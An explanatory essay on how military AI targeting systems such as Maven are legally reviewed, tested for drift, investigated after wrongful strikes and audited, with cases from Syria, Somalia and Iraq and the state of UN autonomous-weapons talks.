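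Treating every retrained model as new ensures that every harmful update is reviewed, but lawyers may have to approve one a week and will probably start approving them without careful scrutiny. If a weapon counts as new only when its function changes, a detector could be retrained a hundred times without another legal review. A better rule would specify in advance which changes require one. Any measurable loss of accuracy on civilian or medical objects, for example, would require a new legal review, as would any new target class or region. Smaller updates could go through graded revalidation.

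A rule that requires re-approval whenever a system is modified would still miss model drift. An unmodified detector that was lawful to use where one vehicle in ten was military may be unacceptable where only one in a hundred is. Commanders have a separate duty to take precautions in each attack, but they may not know that the old test results no longer apply. Legal approval should therefore include operating limits and an expiry date.

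### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

Under the December 2025 draft, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, limit where and how long they operate, reduce bias in data sets and guard against automation bias. They should also prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through machine learning during use.

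The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened it by insisting on changes. The final version dropped references to reliability, predictability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. Those references could have supported a duty to keep provenance records. The report kept the requirement for human control and judgement and the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law.

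Other states read the text narrowly. Shortly before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in the text required anyone to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. In the same session, the chair explained how the report separates autonomous weapons from others. A weapon counts as autonomous if personnel specify a class of target and the weapon determines which objects belong to that class, but not if personnel pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon to attack it, because they have then chosen the targets themselves. Software that only recommends targets to a person also falls outside the definition.

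At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria regretted that a few delegations had made late changes, some of them fundamental, and warned that more discussion without negotiation would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

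The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Red Cross committee called the result a missed opportunity and noted that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported negotiations. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines, but the main producers of these weapons might not join.

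The earliest result is therefore due in late 2028, and it may not be binding. Until then, evaluators have to rely on national rules. Even a strong treaty using this definition would not cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it.

### Speed, proof of fitness and a moratorium

Officials who want faster approval argue that delay can also kill people, because a base remains exposed until its counter-drone system is approved. The Patriot failure at Dhahran supports setting interim limits quickly more than it supports skipping tests. The corrected software arrived a day too late, but a tested instruction to restart the system regularly could have protected the soldiers in the meantime.

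Khlaaf and West want developers to show that a system is safe enough for a specific use before an army adopts it. This puts the burden of proof on the people who have the data. But no realistic number of trials can cover every condition in war, so a strict enough standard would block every system, including some that make fewer mistakes than tired analysts. The requirement is more practical when a system's operating limits are narrow.

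Human Rights Watch has gone further and called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Outsiders cannot currently establish that these systems work, the people who would suffer from their errors have no say, and the offices that might catch the errors have shrunk. A pause would also give armies a reason to publish evidence they now have little incentive to release.

One argument against a moratorium is that it would return decisions to people working from the same databases. The strike on the school in Minab involved outdated information, which can cause errors by an analyst as easily as by a model. It would also be hard to determine when AI is the "basis" of a decision, since an analyst may notice a yellow box and then confirm the target independently.

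The case for a moratorium seems strongest for systems that rate people as possible militants, because ground truth is scarce, the labels depend on a disputed definition, and an error can kill a family at home. The case is weaker for a detector that marks armoured vehicles in open country, where testers can measure the errors and a second source can often reveal them.

### What an outsider can check

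Most of these duties require one official to satisfy another. The table lists what someone without a security clearance could verify.

| Duty | Who shows whom, and when | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | The defense secretary, within 90 days of June's order and after yearly reviews | Whether a new text appears, and its date |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | The programme shows three senior officials, before development and before fielding | Very little, though Congress receives regular reports on approvals through 2029 |
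| Operational testing | Testers show the officials who decide on fielding | The test office's unclassified annual report, if it stays public |
| JSP 936 risk assessment | The project team shows a senior officer, throughout the system's life | The rules, but not the assessments |
| Article 36 review | The state satisfies itself, before it adopts a weapon | Whether the state has a review procedure |

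An outsider can check that a rule exists and sometimes that a report has been published, but not whether a detector recognises ambulances. Armies have a legitimate reason to withhold test results, since an opponent could exploit the weaknesses they reveal.

Defence ministries could disclose more about testing without revealing much sensitive information. A ministry could publish the date of each system's last full test, whether civilian objects were scored separately, and the number of updates since. It could also give the legislature's auditors a hash of the tested version to compare later with the hash of the version in service. The auditors would learn whether the test results still applied to the software in use, but nothing about how the model works.

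## Finding the cause after a failure

After a wrong strike, an army could retrain the model, correct a database, tighten the operating limits or change how operators work. Only some of these would prevent a repeat, so investigators have to find the cause first.

Reviewers first establish what the object really was, using evidence from outside the system. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the military based that figure, all of it from three strikes in Yemen, on intelligence, imagery and public reporting. It did not visit the sites or interview anyone. Reviewers who rely on the same imagery that led to the system's error may repeat it.

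### Five questions

1. Was the system inside its stated limits? Investigators compare the logged place, time, weather, sensor and target type with the approved ranges.
2. Was the input record correct and current? This covers the image and everything the system looked up, such as maps and target records.
3. Does the same model version repeat the error on the saved input? It has to run with its original threshold and settings.
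4. Does the model now fail on similar cases it used to get right?
5. What did the operator see, and for how long?

| Pattern of answers | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Inside the limits, record correct, error repeats, recent cases worse than in testing | Model drift |
| Inside the limits, record correct, error repeats, recent cases no worse | The model's ordinary error rate, or a weakness the tests missed |
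| Record wrong or old, and the error disappears when investigators correct it | Bad data |
| Outside the limits, and the model handles similar cases inside them | Exceeded limits |
| Saved output correct, but the operator acted on something else | Human error, perhaps because of a poor display |
| Saved output wrong, but the error does not repeat | A different version, a hardware fault or random variation |

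Answering the fourth question requires recent images. An unchanged detector normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so its score on the old test images cannot show drift. Suppose it recognised 18 of 20 fuel trucks in testing and 9 of 20 confirmed fuel trucks last month. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 comparisons, so drift is likely.

A single error needs no special explanation, because a detector that is wrong 5% of the time makes an average of one error in every 20 identifications even if nothing has changed. If one of those errors leads to a strike, investigators should ask why nobody required a second source.

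A failure often has several causes acting together. Suppose a detector operating outside its limits in snow marks a bus as a launcher, an old target record lists the site as military, and the operator approves the strike after 20 seconds. Investigators can change one factor at a time by correcting the record, replaying a similar image without snow, or showing the original screen to other operators with more time. Each change that would have prevented the strike points to a separate repair.

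When a platform chains several models, investigators need to replay each stage, using the saved output of the stage before it, and look for the first wrong result. Heidy Khlaaf says in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that such systems feed into one another, each with its own flaws. For example, a vision model may have reported "truck, 55%", which a language model then summarised as "launcher". Because language models can give different answers to the same input, one correct replay is weak evidence that a stage was not at fault. Investigators need 29 replays to have a 95% chance of reproducing an error that occurs one time in ten.

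Lawfare published an argument that the way the Pentagon selects targets is to blame for the strike on the school in Minab, whether or not AI was involved. Even if that is right, investigators need to know what the software did to work out which other targets must be rechecked.

Units also have to decide what to do while they wait. Hudson, a commentator for Foreign Policy in Focus, notes that software companies may stop new releases after too many failures until they understand the problem, but that Maven has no equally clear public requirement to slow down after grave civilian harm. Stopping updates would preserve the evidence but could leave a known fault in service. It seems better to store a copy of the failed version and stop using the system for the kind of task it failed at.

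### What the system has to save

| Evidence | What to save |
|---|---|
| Model version | A copy that still runs, its hash, its threshold and its settings |
| Inputs | The raw image and the processed version that the model received |
| Confidence | Scores for every class, including those below the threshold |
| Data lineage | The source, date and version of each record and map, and any lookup that failed |
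| Operator actions | The contents of the screen, each selection or refusal, and the times |

The US military appears to lack even a basic record of this kind for some strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) examines the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, during American strikes on more than 85 targets in February 2024. US Central Command's chief technology officer said at the time that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

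When journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said that an investigation had found no indication that anyone used it. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the technology officer had described. If the military has no way of knowing, the investigation's finding is weak evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

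If each strike record had included the software's name and version, the journalists' question would have been answered. Storage is a poor reason to leave them out, since even saving images of the targets would take a manageable amount of space. An uncompressed colour image of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels takes up about 48 megabytes, so saving one for each of 1,000 targets a day would take 48 gigabytes a day, or about 18 terabytes a year.

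Two kinds of failure need extra steps to preserve evidence. If a detector misses a vehicle, no alert triggers the system to save a record, so it has to keep all its imagery for a fixed period, such as 30 days. An attack drone destroys its own log when it hits something. It can send a short record before impact if the radio link works, and its crew can save a copy of the software, map and operating limits before launch.

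### A change in the world or a fault in the data

Suppose a platform's records show fewer vehicle movements in a district. The vehicles may have left, or the software may have failed to match sightings to vehicles and entered zeros. A method that Leest and colleagues published in October 2026 separates such causes by using logs of how the data reached the model:

1. For each case, the software records whether a field was missing, whether a lookup failed, how old the stored data were, how far processing lagged behind the live feed, and which version of the processing code ran. A jump in any of these suggests a data fault.
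2. Developers take older cases with known answers and damage them in the same way. If 30% of recent lookups failed, they blank out the same fields in 30% of the old cases.
3. They weight the old cases to match the present mix, using only data that the fault did not affect. If dusk images have risen from 20% to 50% of the total, each old dusk image counts 2.5 times.
4. They score the model on the result, then score it again without the fault to see how much a repair would help.

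For example, a detector might use a drone's altitude to estimate the size of objects. It might be right 90% of the time in daylight and 60% at dusk with the altitude, but only 80% and 30% without it.

| Overall accuracy | Old mix, 20% dusk | New mix, 50% dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude available | 84% | 75% |
| Altitude missing | 70% | 55% |

If both the altitude and the light change, accuracy falls from 84% to 55%. Restoring the altitude would recover 20 points, although a test on the old mix would have predicted only 14. The other nine points come from the change in light, and no repair to the data will recover them.

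Leest and colleagues showed that assuming the wrong cause can be worse than assuming nothing has changed. They estimated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of a model that predicted which subscribers would leave a music service. To create a data fault, they set the listening data of half the users to zero. A method that assumed faulty data missed the true score by 0.05, while one that assumed a real change in behaviour missed it by 0.16. Assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of 0.09.

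They then added faults to real datasets in which the population also differed. Across twelve of these datasets with missing data, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points when they assumed no change. Reproducing only the population change reduced the error to about 2.5 points, reproducing only the fault reduced it to about 2.7, and reproducing both reduced it to 1.7. On records of loan defaults with missing data, however, assuming no change gave the most accurate estimate of the F1 score.

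A simulated twelve-week run of the music model, with five faults, comes closest to an actual investigation. In week 6, user profile lookups failed in a substantial share of cases, but fixing them would have helped little. A changed table of payment types did more damage. An army should not assume that the most conspicuous alert explains a failure. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the rate at which users left nearly doubled, for reasons nobody established.

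That miss matters for military use because the weighting assumes that cases which look alike on the unaffected data still have the same answers, and captured tanks or new camouflage would break this assumption. The experiments used tables of numbers instead of images, and the researchers inserted the faults themselves. In the main experiments, they gave the method the correct list of faults. With four faults at once, its estimates improved as it received more of the list, but nobody tested what happens when investigators blame a fault that did not occur. For now, the method seems better suited to target records and sensor readings than to images.

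### What casualty figures cannot settle

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, looked for Maven's effects in the record of US strikes. Bot Mutiny gives the investigation's figures for Somalia in the two years before and after the software arrived in December 2017.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
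| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes and 19 to the increase in deaths per strike, though neither figure measures Maven's effect.

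Until the Trump administration loosened the rules that year, strikes in parts of Somalia required near certainty that the target was present and civilians would be unharmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, notes that the new rules also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. The military relied more on private contractors too. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the deaths per strike or both.

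Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the rise in strikes. It could also have made each strike safer than it would have been under the looser rules alone. The gap between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 could also be due to chance, since with so few strikes a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

Palantir told the investigation that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reading of the figures. The figures don't show that AI increased harm either, although the headline suggests it did.

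A list of the strikes that used Maven would help but would not be enough. Even under identical rules, analysts would need nearly 700 strikes with the software and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1 in 7 and 1 in 5. Commanders might also use the software mainly for difficult strikes, which would make it look worse than it is.

Investigating a single strike can reveal more about causes. In 2018 a US missile killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter near El Buur, in Somalia, and the military announced that it had killed five "terrorists". According to 1619 Education, a review released under the Freedom of Information Act found that analysts felt pressure to strike quickly and could not agree on how many people were in the vehicle. The investigation also blamed faulty intelligence and an inexperienced team, according to The Continent's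 *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. It is unclear whether Maven played any part, but retraining a model would not have fixed the haste or the inexperience.

### The strike at Barisha

Maven reportedly played a part in the 2019 strike near the village of Barisha, Syria, in which a man named Barakat lost an arm and two of his friends died. The software picked out their van during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, and the ground commander called in the attack.

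NPR sued the Pentagon to obtain its redacted report of June 2020, which sets out what troops did:

- At 11:26 p.m. they saw the van approach an intersection where they had just fought. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres.
- At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then struck the van as it kept moving. At 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react.
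- The men fled, and US forces fired at them again. A pilot had taken a second explosion as a sign of weapons in the van, but reviewers could not later establish what it was.

The Pentagon concluded that the men were combatants who had shown hostile intent by ignoring the warning. Troops had also fired near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, though Barakat said he saw no such warning. At 15 miles an hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres, so the troops seem to have had time to warn its occupants sooner.

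The published sequence does not include the time of Maven's alert. If the alert came a minute before the troops saw the van, they had time that they did not use. If it came just before the warning shots, it may have added to the rush. The model version, its confidence and the operator's screen are also unpublished, so outsiders can answer only part of the fifth question. If Barakat's account is right, the available evidence suggests human error, under rules that allowed very little time for a warning to work.

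The Pentagon's own evidence was thin. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex on why the men counted as enemy fighters, "if the existing intelligence so supports", but Central Command found no record that anyone wrote it. Reviewers did not contact Barakat. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars, points out that the reviewers also treated missing metadata as a reason to doubt photographs of the scene. Messaging services commonly remove metadata, and Airwars found no demand for it in about 1,300 earlier reviews. The reviewers could have compared the photographs with their own aerial images instead.

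The second review was to make a "final determination" of whether the men were civilians, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024). Its results have not been released.

### Letting outsiders check secret findings

Armies have good reasons to withhold some technical findings, at least until every unit has a repaired version of the system. Saved images can reveal what a sensor can detect. Operators may speak more openly if investigators will not publish their names.

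The reasons for keeping a fault secret weaken once an army has repaired it. Congress's auditors published the Patriot's exact timing error in 1992, when the corrected software was already in use. It is harder to declare a machine-learning fault repaired, because retraining may only reduce it. Some details of such faults could reasonably stay secret for longer, but that doesn't justify withholding the general cause.

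An army could seal the evidence in a file within days of a failure and publish the file's hash. Reviewers with security clearance, such as a legislature's auditors assisted by independent engineers, could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the file since. They could not tell from the hash whether the file was complete, so they would also need to compare the file with logs from the supplier and neighbouring systems.

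The reviewers should rerun the saved inputs themselves on an isolated computer, since a written summary may leave out the replay that failed. They should also choose the cases and include some strikes that the army considers successful, because those may involve wrong identifications. The public could then learn the category of cause, which of the five questions the evidence answered, and whether the reviewers agreed with the army. A published finding such as "Outside its operating limits, reviewers agree" would be of little use to an opponent.

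The army would still control the clearances and the computers, and reviewers who disagreed could not publish their technical reasons. A legislature can limit the army's power by giving reviewers a legal right to the logs and requiring them to report publicly whenever the army refuses access or has not kept the evidence.
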